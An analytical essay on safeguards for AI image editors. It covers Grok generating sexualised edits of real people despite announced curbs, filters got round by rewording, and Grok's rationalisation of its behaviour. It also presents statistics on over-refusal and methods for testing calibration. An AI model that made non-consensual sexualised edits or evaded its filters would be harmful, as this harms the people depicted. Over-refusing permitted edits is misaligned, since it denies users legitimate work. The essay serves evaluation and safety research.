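X first limited the account's image tools to paying users. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The editing rule applied everywhere. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also blocked users from generating such images of real people, but only where the images were illegal. The two rules are hard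 to apply separately, because a generative editor may redraw the whole picture when it makes an edit.

The announcement concerned Grok on X, but people could also use Grok through its own app and website, where journalists quickly found gaps. That same evening, reporters used a free account in the app to make bikini pictures of a person, according to *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026). Two days later, The Guardian's *X still allowing users to post sexualised images generated by Grok* (2026) described a test of the web version. Reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women, asked Grok to put them in bikinis, and received videos of the women stripping, which they could post on X.

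Conger and colleagues found that the account on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot (2026) reports that rewording a request was often enough to get round the restrictions. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes a later test in which a reporter uploaded photographs of himself and, with little resistance, got pictures of himself in bikinis and fetish gear. The new filters seem to have responded to particular words, garments and women's bodies. These are easier to detect than whether a person is real, but they are poor substitutes for checking that.

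On 26 January, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that the tool still worked in the app, and on X for verified users in the UK, the US and the EU. The test used a photograph of a reporter who had agreed to it. Grok said it did not know who the person was, and added, "that's exactly why I treat this as fictional/fun image editing". This reply fits what the system did, although a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the system works, because a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

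It also describes the most extreme form of the relaxed default, which treats a person as fictional until something proves otherwise. This protects celebrities most, because a model may recognise them, and people like the colleague least, because nothing in her portrait proves that she exists.

### What Grok did when told there was no consent

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which Grok was told that the photographs showed real people who had not consented, information an image-editing model normally lacks. Six men and three women sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, but claimed the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating poses, but never for full nudity or explicit sex acts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even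 when told subjects don't consent* gives the numerical results.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter described a shy colleague who had been abused as a child and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent". Grok returned two pictures of the man in a small bikini, covered in oil.

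The counts don't specify how many of the 55 prompts carried each warning, so they can't show whether the warnings had any effect. But Grok complied with at least 76% of the prompts that mentioned that the person was vulnerable, because it would have complied with 31 of 41 even if all ten unsuccessful prompts had mentioned this.

In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82% in the first round. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Across both rounds, 24 prompts did not produce such an image, but only seven replies described a request as inappropriate. For other prompts, Grok gave no reply, returned a generic error or produced a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly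 identical prompts, so refusing was technically possible.

The people in the photographs were all reporters taking part in the test, so Grok didn't sexualise anyone against their will. This doesn't justify its decisions, because it had no access to that information. An image-editing model has to act on the evidence available to it, and here all of that evidence favoured refusal.

A user's admission that consent is missing is much stronger evidence than a claim to have it, because the admission makes the user less likely to get the edit. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users lack consent and 20 of them admit it, while one of the other 9,000 falsely says the same, perhaps to test the system. The admission raises the chance that consent is missing from 10% to 95%, whereas a ticked consent box in the earlier illustration lowered it only to 9.2%. An editor should therefore give more weight to statements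 that make an edit look worse than to those that make it look better.

X's announcement of the rule about "real people" also didn't say what to assume when a person might be real, and nobody can apply the rule without deciding that. A rule against putting a photorealistic person from an uploaded picture into more revealing clothes would have been easier to enforce, because the editor can check it by comparing the upload with the result. This rule would cover men, leotards and strangers, but it would also stop performers from using such edits to advertise themselves unless they passed a live selfie check.

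Grok's treatment of nudity suggests that rules about the output are easier to enforce. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nude images even while it edited photographs to show people in revealing clothes.

### Public figures

Public figures are a special case because models can often recognise them and because other people have good reasons to make pictures of them without asking permission.

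For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI tried to prevent pictures of public figures. It kept a blocklist of names, had ChatGPT remove names from prompts, and used a classifier to catch public figures in the finished pictures. In a request for LeBron James as a jockey, for example, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a professional basketball player". When OpenAI ran 500 difficult prompts from an early trial, ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image component refused 29.0%. Another 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. A picture without a public figure may satisfy someone who wants a jockey, but not a satirist whose joke depends on a particular politician.

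OpenAI replaced this block with an opt-out in 2025 because it did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, as Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out, though politicians apparently did not. An opt-out is easy to apply when a prompt contains a name, but if a photograph shows an unnamed person, the model has to recognise the face.

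OpenAI then took the opposite approach with its Sora video app, which blocked public figures unless they had enrolled their own likeness. The company said it had made its rules stricter than those for still images because video was more realistic and added motion and sound.

The scope of OpenAI's written rules has also varied. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing a picture of any real individual without explicit consent. Taken literally, that would stop a user from brightening a holiday snapshot with strangers in it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also ban impersonation, defamation and non-consensual intimate content. They have no separate rule for public figures' likenesses, so they probably allow a cartoon of a minister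 but not a realistic picture of the minister's arrest. An editing model can partly judge from the picture whether viewers might take it for a photograph of a real event.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans non-consensual intimate imagery and undisclosed impersonation that is meant to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. This leaves room for satire and news, but an image-editing model can't observe whether a user intends to deceive, so it has to infer this from the request and the likely effect of the picture.

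xAI's rules depend more heavily on whether a person is real. A vendor's summary, Atlas Cloud's *Grok XAI NSFW Image Policy in 2026* (2026), describes a ban on pornographic depictions of real people, whether photorealistic or stylised. But Elon Musk has also said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. An editor that follows both rules has to tell a real person from an imaginary one before it can decide about a nude.

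Grok's treatment of famous people has been less consistent than either rule. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Grok's image and video tool generally allowed celebrities but would not depict Donald Trump as pregnant. That request could well have been satire. The Guardian found that in January 2026 the web version still responded to prompts to undress senior female politicians.

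Satirists have a strong case for using a politician's likeness without consent, because requiring consent would let people in power block caricatures that criticise them. But satirists usually need only a recognisable face and an exaggerated situation, so the picture doesn't have to pass for a photograph. The joke should also be visible in the picture itself, because a screenshot can leave out a caption that identifies it as satire.

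A believable picture of a false arrest could pass as evidence of a crime. It may reach voters who never see the correction, and an editor can't control where it goes. The staged version therefore seems reasonable, even though some satirists will object that it loses the deadpan realism they use to fool the viewer for a moment.

News organisations have little need for a model that fabricates realistic pictures of real people. They may want to brighten a politician's portrait or blur bystanders, and the model should do either for anyone. To illustrate an event that nobody photographed, they can use a drawing or a visibly marked reconstruction. A newspaper reporting on a fake can show the existing image with a label instead of making a new one.

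### What a refusal can reveal

If an editor has special rules for people it recognises, its refusals can reveal whom it recognised, even when its messages give no reason. Suppose 2% of faces are on a protected list, and the editor refuses a harmless edit for all of them but only 10% of other faces. After one refusal, the chance that the face is on the list rises from 2% to about 17%. If the editor refuses three such edits of the same face, and its refusals for unlisted faces are independent of one another, the chance rises to about 95%.

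This reveals little about a well-known politician, but some people on such a list may have left public life, changed their appearance or moved away from someone dangerous. DALL·E 3's method of rewriting prompts could expose them too. If an editor used that method on an unnamed photograph and showed the user the new prompt, the words "a professional basketball player" would reveal the person's occupation.

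A refusal can reveal that the editor recognised a face, even if everyone who is refused sees the same message. The editor should therefore also give recognised and unrecognised faces the same answer wherever possible. If it offers everyone a staged crime scene instead of a realistic one, users can't tell from the result whether it recognised a politician. Where it must refuse some people, a refusal reveals less if most others are refused too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the person pictured is on the editor's list of people it recognises. If the editor refuses an edit for everyone on the list and for 95% of people not on it, a refusal raises that chance only to 2.1%.

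The explanation for a refusal should describe the edit without mentioning the person's identity, for example, by saying that the editor doesn't make realistic pictures of people at crime scenes. The user can then ask for a poster instead. This approach can't hide an opt-out that blocks even harmless pictures, because the editor would make the same picture of someone who hadn't opted out. It is therefore safer to apply such opt-outs to prompts that name the person. A refusal then reveals that the person has probably opted out, but it doesn't help a stranger put a name to a face.

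## Testing whether the caution is calibrated

An image-editing model can have sensible rules, such as offering a staged crime scene instead of a realistic one, and still apply them badly. Two tests can reveal this. The first is whether its probabilities are accurate, so that about 5% of the requests it gives a 5% chance of being wrongful turn out to be wrongful. The second is whether it refuses more often as the real risk rises. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, for example by estimating every risk correctly and then refusing any request with a risk above one in a million.

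### Whether the probabilities come true

Suppose an image-editing model receives 10,000 requests for false scenes and estimates the probability that each is wrongful. If the developer knows which requests are actually wrongful, it can group the requests by estimated probability and count the wrongful ones in each group.

| Stated probability | Requests | Wrongful requests expected | Wrongful requests found | Actual rate |
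|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 | 90 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 150 | 5% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 20% |

The editor's risk estimate is accurate only in the middle row. The error in the top row does the most damage because it changes the decision. The editor carries out 6,000 edits at an estimated risk of 0.5%, but the real risk is 1.5%, which is above the illustrative 1% threshold for false scenes, so it should have declined them. The error in the bottom row is much larger in percentage points, but it changes no decision because 20% and 40% are both far above the threshold.

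The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, hides this. It averages the gaps between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of requests: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.6 percentage points. The harmless bottom row contributes 2.0 of those points. A developer trying to reduce the average would probably start with the wrong row, so it is better to check calibration near the threshold for each kind of edit.

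Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a wrongful request as 1 and any other as 0. Lower scores are better. The editor in the table scores 0.043. An editor that gave every request the overall rate of 4.4% would score 0.042 and be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish wrongful requests from others. The developer therefore also needs a measure of ranking, such as the AUC used for detectors. The editor in the table has an AUC of 0.76, against 0.5 for the one that always answers 4.4%. Because it ranks requests fairly well, the developer can easily correct its probabilities. Replacing 0.5% with 1.5% and 40% with 20% lowers its Brier score to 0.039.

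Calibration on one mix of requests doesn't carry over to another. Developers often build tests in which half the requests are harmful. Suppose an editor gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1, and that estimate is correct for such a test. If only one live request in 100 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. An editor that kept estimating 90% would refuse many harmless edits, such as background changes.

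The hardest part of testing is finding out the truth about each request, and guessing it afterwards is unreliable. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* sorted the people in sexualised pictures on X into groups such as private individuals, content creators and politicians, but these labels were only 52% accurate. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the people targeted, and the true share may be higher because some were probably mislabelled. A test therefore needs many private individuals, and the developer has to know from the start who they are and what they agreed to.

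### Changing one thing at a time

Well-calibrated probabilities don't show what an editor is reacting to. To find that out, a tester can send the same instruction many times and change one thing about the request. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for harmful content in general, keeping the intended harmful picture fixed and varying how it was requested. GPT-5 produced a harmful picture in 26.4% of attempts from text alone, 29.0% when it edited a picture, 31.3% when the request was spread over several turns and 34.8% when it combined two pictures. Because the intended picture was equally harmful each time, a well-designed safeguard would have stopped it about equally often.

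For an image editor, the tester could start with a volunteer's portrait with no manifest and no remark about consent. The table gives the responses that follow from the rules and illustrative numbers used so far. "Same" means the same as in the first row.

| What the tester changes | Change the background | Put the person in a swimsuit | Place the person at a crime scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit | Refuse | Offer a staged version |
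| A volunteer with a different skin tone | Same | Same | Same |
| A public figure | Same | Same | Same |
| A synthetic face with a manifest saying that a model created it | Same | Same | Edit with a visible mark |
| The same synthetic face with the manifest removed | Same | Same | Same |
| The user says the person agreed | Same | Same | Same |
| The user says the person refused | Refuse | Same | Refuse |
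| A live selfie matches the portrait | Same | Edit | Edit with a visible mark |

The expected result in most cells is "Same", so the tester is mainly looking for changes that shouldn't happen. If the editor is more likely to make the swimsuit picture when the user types "she agreed", anyone can bypass its caution by typing that. If it is more likely to make the picture when a synthetic face without a manifest replaces the volunteer, some part of it is classifying the face as synthetic from the pixels. The tester should then check how often it misclassifies real volunteers as synthetic.

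Of the changes tested, only the user's statement that the person objected should stop the editor from replacing the background. In the earlier illustration, an admission that consent was missing raised the probability of a wrongful edit to 95%, which is above even the 80% threshold for backgrounds. The same statement doesn't visibly change the result for the swimsuit, because the editor already refuses that edit. The tester therefore needs an edit near the threshold to see whether such statements affect the editor's decisions. For example, the editor might agree to put a glass of beer in an unknown adult's hand, but it should refuse if the user says the person objected.

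The volunteers have agreed to every edit in the test, whatever the tester tells the editor, as in Reuters' test of Grok.

The tester should send each variant in a new conversation from a fresh test account. Otherwise, an editor that takes earlier attempts into account, as it should, would become more cautious as the test went on, and the tester might attribute that caution to the tenth portrait when the previous nine had caused it. The tester should also send each request several times, since an editor can allow an edit once and refuse it the next time.

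Skin tone needs more care, because recolouring a portrait would leave traces that a detector might pick up. A better method is to photograph many volunteers in the same room, light and clothes, then pair each darker-skinned person with a lighter-skinned person matched by age and sex. Suppose a tester sends 200 such pairs to an editor, which refuses both portraits in 28 pairs, only the darker-skinned person's in 12 and only the lighter-skinned person's in 3. The refusal rates are 20% for darker-skinned people and 15.5% for lighter-skinned people. If the portraits were unpaired, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, uses only the 15 pairs in which the editor refused one portrait but not the other. If skin tone made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

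*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that Meta's text-to-image model was less likely to refuse some inappropriate requests about Black girls than the same requests about White or Asian girls. An average refusal rate would have hidden this difference.

Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal treatment, because the editor may alter people's faces differently once it agrees to an edit. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that three editing models lightened the skin in 72% to 75% of edits of Indian and Black people's portraits, compared with 54% for East Asian and 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian people's portraits, compared with 1% for White people. The audit used equal numbers from each group, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial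 Editing* (2026) found that skin tone made little difference to whether most models carried out the requested edit, but that the models made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men. A tester should therefore keep the finished pictures and compare the faces to find changes the user didn't request, such as lighter skin when they asked for a new background.

### What EditSafetyBench measured

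In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran EditSafetyBench, a large controlled test of commercial editors. They used 660 pictures in 11 risk categories, such as violence, sexual content and politics. Half the pictures were safe and half unsafe, and each group contained equal numbers of human-made and AI-generated pictures. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions, giving 5,940 combinations. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three would reduce harm, for instance by blurring identifying details, and three would make the picture more harmful. Because the instructions were the same for every picture, any difference in how an editor responded to safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

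They sent all the pairs to four systems. Two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, called Gemini and GPT below.

| Requests | Blocked by Gemini | Blocked by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| All benign edits | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| Neutral and harm-reducing edits of safe pictures | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Harm-reducing edits of unsafe pictures | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral edits of unsafe pictures | 24.2% | 22.4% |
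| Edits with unsafe intent | 87.1% | 81.6% |

The first row combines the second and third, so its figures of 14.0% and 11.5% include attempts to blur or tone down unsafe pictures. Both systems blocked about a fifth of those attempts. When a system makes this mistake with a street photograph, strangers stay recognisable.

The safe pictures also came from risky subject areas, which made refusals more likely. On a separate set of 200 everyday pictures, Gemini blocked 3.6% of benign edits and GPT blocked 0.7%. These rates are probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen. Refusals of unsafe requests also changed on the everyday pictures. GPT blocked only 68.5% of them, so it relied partly on the picture looking risky and may miss unsafe edits to harmless-looking pictures like the colleague's office portrait.

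Refusals clearly rose with the risk in the instruction, but when the instruction was unsafe, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these unsafe edits on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones, and GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. Particular words may have mattered more than meaning. GPT refused one unsafe instruction every time and allowed another a third of the time, although an automated moderation tool had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that a word such as "inappropriate" triggered the refusals.

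The other two systems show that blocking can depend heavily on how a model is deployed. Alibaba's Qwen image editor blocked nothing when the researchers ran it on their own computers, but a version of the same model on Alibaba's online service blocked 7.2% of the unsafe-intent requests, always with an unexplained error.

For Gemini and GPT, the share of edits allowed differed by less than two percentage points between human-made and AI-generated pictures. This could mean that the editors apply the same rules to both or that they can't tell them apart, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The test also didn't vary who was in the picture, whether they existed or whether they had agreed, so it doesn't show how those factors affect which edits are allowed.

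The benchmark gives a higher score to models that block more neutral edits of unsafe pictures. Its definition of political content includes pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so a model could gain credit for refusing to brighten a photograph of a minister. Gemini allowed 34.8% of all requests involving the political pictures labelled unsafe. Even if it blocked every request with unsafe intent, it must also have blocked at least 48% of the neutral and harm-reducing ones. GPT allowed 70.4% of all requests on the same pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response to neutral edits is debatable.

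The researchers also recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not what the picture showed. A system that answered a request for a realistic crime scene with an obvious film poster would count as having allowed an unsafe edit. Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash Image nor gpt-image-1-mini is its company's newest image model, so the percentages may not describe today's products, but the same test design can be used on newer models.

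### The price of an extra layer of refusals

OpenAI's March 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator show how much of a drawback one added safeguard had. OpenAI first tested the system with only its filters on prompts and finished pictures, then with the chat model's refusals added. It used prompts from outside testers who had tried to break the safeguards, automatically generated prompts with the same aim, and text prompts meant to reflect ordinary use.

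| Test prompts | Unsafe results | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful refusals per unsafe result prevented, if half the requests are harmful | The same, if one request in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% | About 5 | About 530 |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% | About 12 | About 1,100 |
| Reflecting ordinary use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% | About 1 | About 100 |

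On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented unsafe results for 1.6% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked another 8.5% of benign ones. If harmful and benign requests were equally common, there would be about 5 wrongful refusals for each unsafe result prevented (8.5/1.6). If only one request in 100 were harmful, there would be about 530 (99 × 8.5/1.6).

This calculation assumes that OpenAI calculated the unsafe rate from harmful requests alone and the refusal rate from benign requests alone. The 2025 document doesn't give the denominators. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) supports the assumption, because it uses the same two measures and describes one as how well the system blocks unsafe content and the other as how well it avoids wrongly blocking benign content. If OpenAI divided both by all the conversations, the ratio of 5 would hold only for the mix of requests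 in that test, and the figure of 530 would have no basis.

Whether the extra layer is worth having depends on how many wrongful refusals one unsafe result is judged to equal. At the illustrative weight of 99 for a false scene, the trade in the first row is worthwhile only if more than about 5% of requests are harmful. At the weight of 999 for a sexualised edit, the threshold is about 0.5%. But the first row pools many kinds of content, and the trade differs between them. For erotic content, the chat model's refusals cut the unsafe rate from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. If one request in 100 is harmful, that is about 350 wrongful refusals per unsafe result prevented, well under 999. The test had only 364 conversations, though, so the 0.8-point improvement reflects at most about three of them.

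The results were very different for prompts that reflected ordinary use. Extra refusals were rare, and so were the unsafe results they prevented. Both changes were about 0.3 points after rounding, so the true ratio could be half or twice the one in the table. These prompts also contained no uploaded pictures, so even the most realistic of the three tests didn't cover cases like the colleague's portrait. A developer who tested only with hostile prompts would probably overestimate how many ordinary users a safeguard annoys, because benign requests in such a set tend to resemble harmful ones.

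The Sora 2 card compares how well the video generator's safeguards handle adult nudity and sexual content with and without a real person's likeness. They missed 1.60% of unsafe material with a likeness and 3.96% without one. The rate of wrongful blocks was also lower with a likeness, at 2.40% compared with 3.80%. If OpenAI had only applied a stricter cut-off to likenesses, wrongful blocks should have risen. Better safeguards could explain the result, but so could easier test prompts. A paired test, using the same prompts with and without a likeness, would have ruled out the second explanation.

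The cards for newer image models give developers and outsiders less information. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the September card for Images 2.5 both report results on prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures, but neither gives a rate of wrongful refusals. A system that refused every request would get a perfect score for blocking unsafe pictures, so these cards can't show whether OpenAI's caution is calibrated. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6.

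A developer could start with OVERT, a collection of 4,600 prompts that seem harmful but are benign and 1,785 that are unsafe. *SafeEditor* (2025), which presents a model that repairs unsafe pictures instead of blocking them, used this collection. OVERT tests pictures generated from text, so the developer would still have to add portraits and edits.

### Rare errors

An image-editing model's worst mistakes should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^300, which equals 5% when r is just under 1%. So a system that fails once in 100 requests would still show no failures in about one such test in twenty. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

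The September card for Images 2.5 reports that 0.52% of its sexual prompts led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but all the percentages in that category fit a total of 193, so 0.52% would be one picture. The usual 95% confidence interval for one failure in 193 runs from about 0.01% to almost 3%. For extremism the card reports 0.00%, which fits no failures in 39 prompts and is still consistent with a true rate of about 7%.

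Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. The older Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 2.07% on the same sexual prompts, which is consistent with four pictures. The drop to 0.52% is a reduction of three quarters, but it amounts to only three fewer pictures. OpenAI notes that the differences in unsafe pictures shown were not statistically significant in any category. It would need about 800 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming a drop that large.

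Rerunning the same prompts provides less information than testing new ones, because a prompt that gets an unsafe picture through once is likely to do so again. In April, OpenAI tested the standard mode of Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts, and 27 of the resulting pictures were unsafe and got past both filters. The thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures that OpenAI reran the prompts until it had 6,944 results, of which 58 were unsafe and got past both filters. The failure rates are almost equal, at 0.9% and 0.8%, but the second is less certain than it would be if it came from 6,944 different prompts.

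The model that judges whether pictures break the rules can also create or hide rare errors. Companies and researchers usually rely on such a model because people can't check thousands of pictures. If it wrongly failed 0.5% of acceptable pictures, it would produce about one false failure among 193 acceptable pictures. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the average scores of three judging models and those of three people. This suggests that the models rate the seriousness of violations much as people do, but they could still miss an unusual failure.

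*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tests whether models decline impossible edits, such as changing the third pond in a picture with only one, and counts wrongful refusals as well as correct ones. To check the paper's automated judge, the researchers had people review samples of 200 responses in which each of the judge's verdicts appeared equally often. They point out that such a sample measures agreement with the judge but can't be used to estimate how often models refuse. A developer who reviewed equal numbers of allowed and refused swimsuit edits would have the same problem and would have to weight each group by its real size.

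No test before release can measure failure rates as low as those that matter at full scale. People make billions of pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, and if one edit in a million were wrongful, every billion edits would include 1,000 wrongful ones. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a tester would need to run 3 million random requests without a failure.

### Whose photographs to use

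A paired test needs portraits of real people and requests that would harm them, so the test itself can do harm. Many researchers avoid this by using synthetic faces. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a faint pattern to a photograph so that freely available editing models can't edit it well. The researchers tested it on 300 edits, a third of them harmless, a third defamatory and a third gory. A Google model generated all the starting pictures, and every person in them is invented. The researchers avoided using real people, including celebrities, because an edit that shows someone in a compromising situation could damage their reputation.

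They then tested the tool on 40 real photographs with ordinary instructions. FLUX.2, one of the editing models, completed 75% of the edits without protection and 2.5%, or one of the 40, with it. Because the sample is small, the true rate with protection could plausibly be as high as about 13%. Synthetic faces are still a reasonable choice for the main test, because the tool works by disturbing the pixels, whether or not the person exists.

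Synthetic faces are less suitable for testing an editor that has to protect real people, because they change what the test measures. If the editor puts a synthetic woman in a swimsuit, it may have recognised the generator's watermark and relaxed its rules, or it may be willing to undress anyone. If it refuses, it may be protecting people who could be real, or it may refuse every swimsuit edit. Synthetic faces also can't show whether the editor recognises a politician or correctly handles a match with a live selfie.

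Results from synthetic pictures do sometimes carry over. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes a system that finds whatever a phrase refers to in a picture and should decline phrases such as "the immigrant", because a photograph can't show whether someone is an immigrant. Its developers trained the refusals only on synthetic pictures and tested them on 4,317 real photographs. The system refused 99.7% of requests that used words from its training and only 1.2% of harmless ones such as "the person with glasses". When requests it should have declined used words it had never seen, it refused only 12.5%. The refusals it had learned therefore carried over well to real photographs but rarely extended to new wording. An image editor might behave differently, but its developer can check by repeating the synthetic test on a smaller set of real portraits.

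Those portraits should come from paid adult volunteers. The volunteers should know which edits the tester will request, who will see the results, and when the tester will delete them. They should also be able to exclude kinds of edits and withdraw. If the editing model belongs to another company, they need to know that their portraits will reach that company's servers. Employees of the developer are a poor choice if they can't comfortably say no.

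A developer can test its own editor without making most of the harmful pictures. It can switch off the image generator, run the checks that come before it on the portrait and instruction, and record whether they would have allowed the edit. This also makes it possible to test photographs of public figures, who are unlikely to volunteer. Testing the checks on finished pictures still requires pictures, but the developer can use synthetic people or mild edits of volunteers. Outside testers usually can't switch off the generator, so they depend more heavily on volunteers.

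With the agreement of a child and a parent, a tester can measure how often the editor wrongly refuses harmless edits to the child's pictures, such as repairing an old school photograph. Nobody should make sexualised pictures of children to test whether the editor refuses to produce them. The tester can instead switch off the generator and check whether the editor refuses the instructions. Synthetic portraits can be used for this test because the editor should refuse for any photorealistic child, real or not.

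### Monitoring after release

An editor's calibration can change even if its rules stay the same, as users learn which wordings work, generators improve and more files arrive with manifests. The developer should therefore repeat the paired test after every update and keep some of the portraits and instructions secret, because a team that repeatedly tunes a filter against the same examples will do better on those than on new ones.

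Complaints reveal some errors but give a distorted error rate, and they help only if somebody acts on them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported pictures to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement. For Sora 2, OpenAI promised in-app reporting, human review of patterns of misuse and a chance for users to respond when it penalised them. Counting how many of those responses succeed would help reveal wrongful decisions, although it would miss people who don't bother to appeal.

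Random checks are better for estimating rates. Reviewers can look at a random sample of allowed and refused requests and judge whether the editor followed its own rules. They usually can't judge whether the person in the picture agreed to the edit, because they see the same portrait and request that the editor saw. Reviewers also have to look at private pictures, so the sample should be small and the company should tell users about the reviews.

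The developer can estimate how many refusals stop people from editing pictures of themselves by letting some refused users prove that they are the person in the picture. Suppose an editor refuses swimsuit edits of unknown adults and offers a live selfie check to 1,000 randomly chosen users it has just refused. If 300 pass, at least about 30% of those refusals stopped people from editing pictures of themselves, allowing for the few who cheated the check. The other 700 may have been trying to edit pictures of someone else or may not have wanted to scan their faces, so the true share could be much higher.

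The edits that the editor allowed are harder to check. The person in the picture could say whether an edit was wrongful, but the developer usually doesn't know who that is. When people report pictures of themselves, the developer can use a watermark to match those pictures to its logs and look up the probability that the editor gave at the time. If many of the reported edits had a stated risk below 0.5%, the editor is probably overconfident in the range where it allows false scenes. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody has found the pictures yet.
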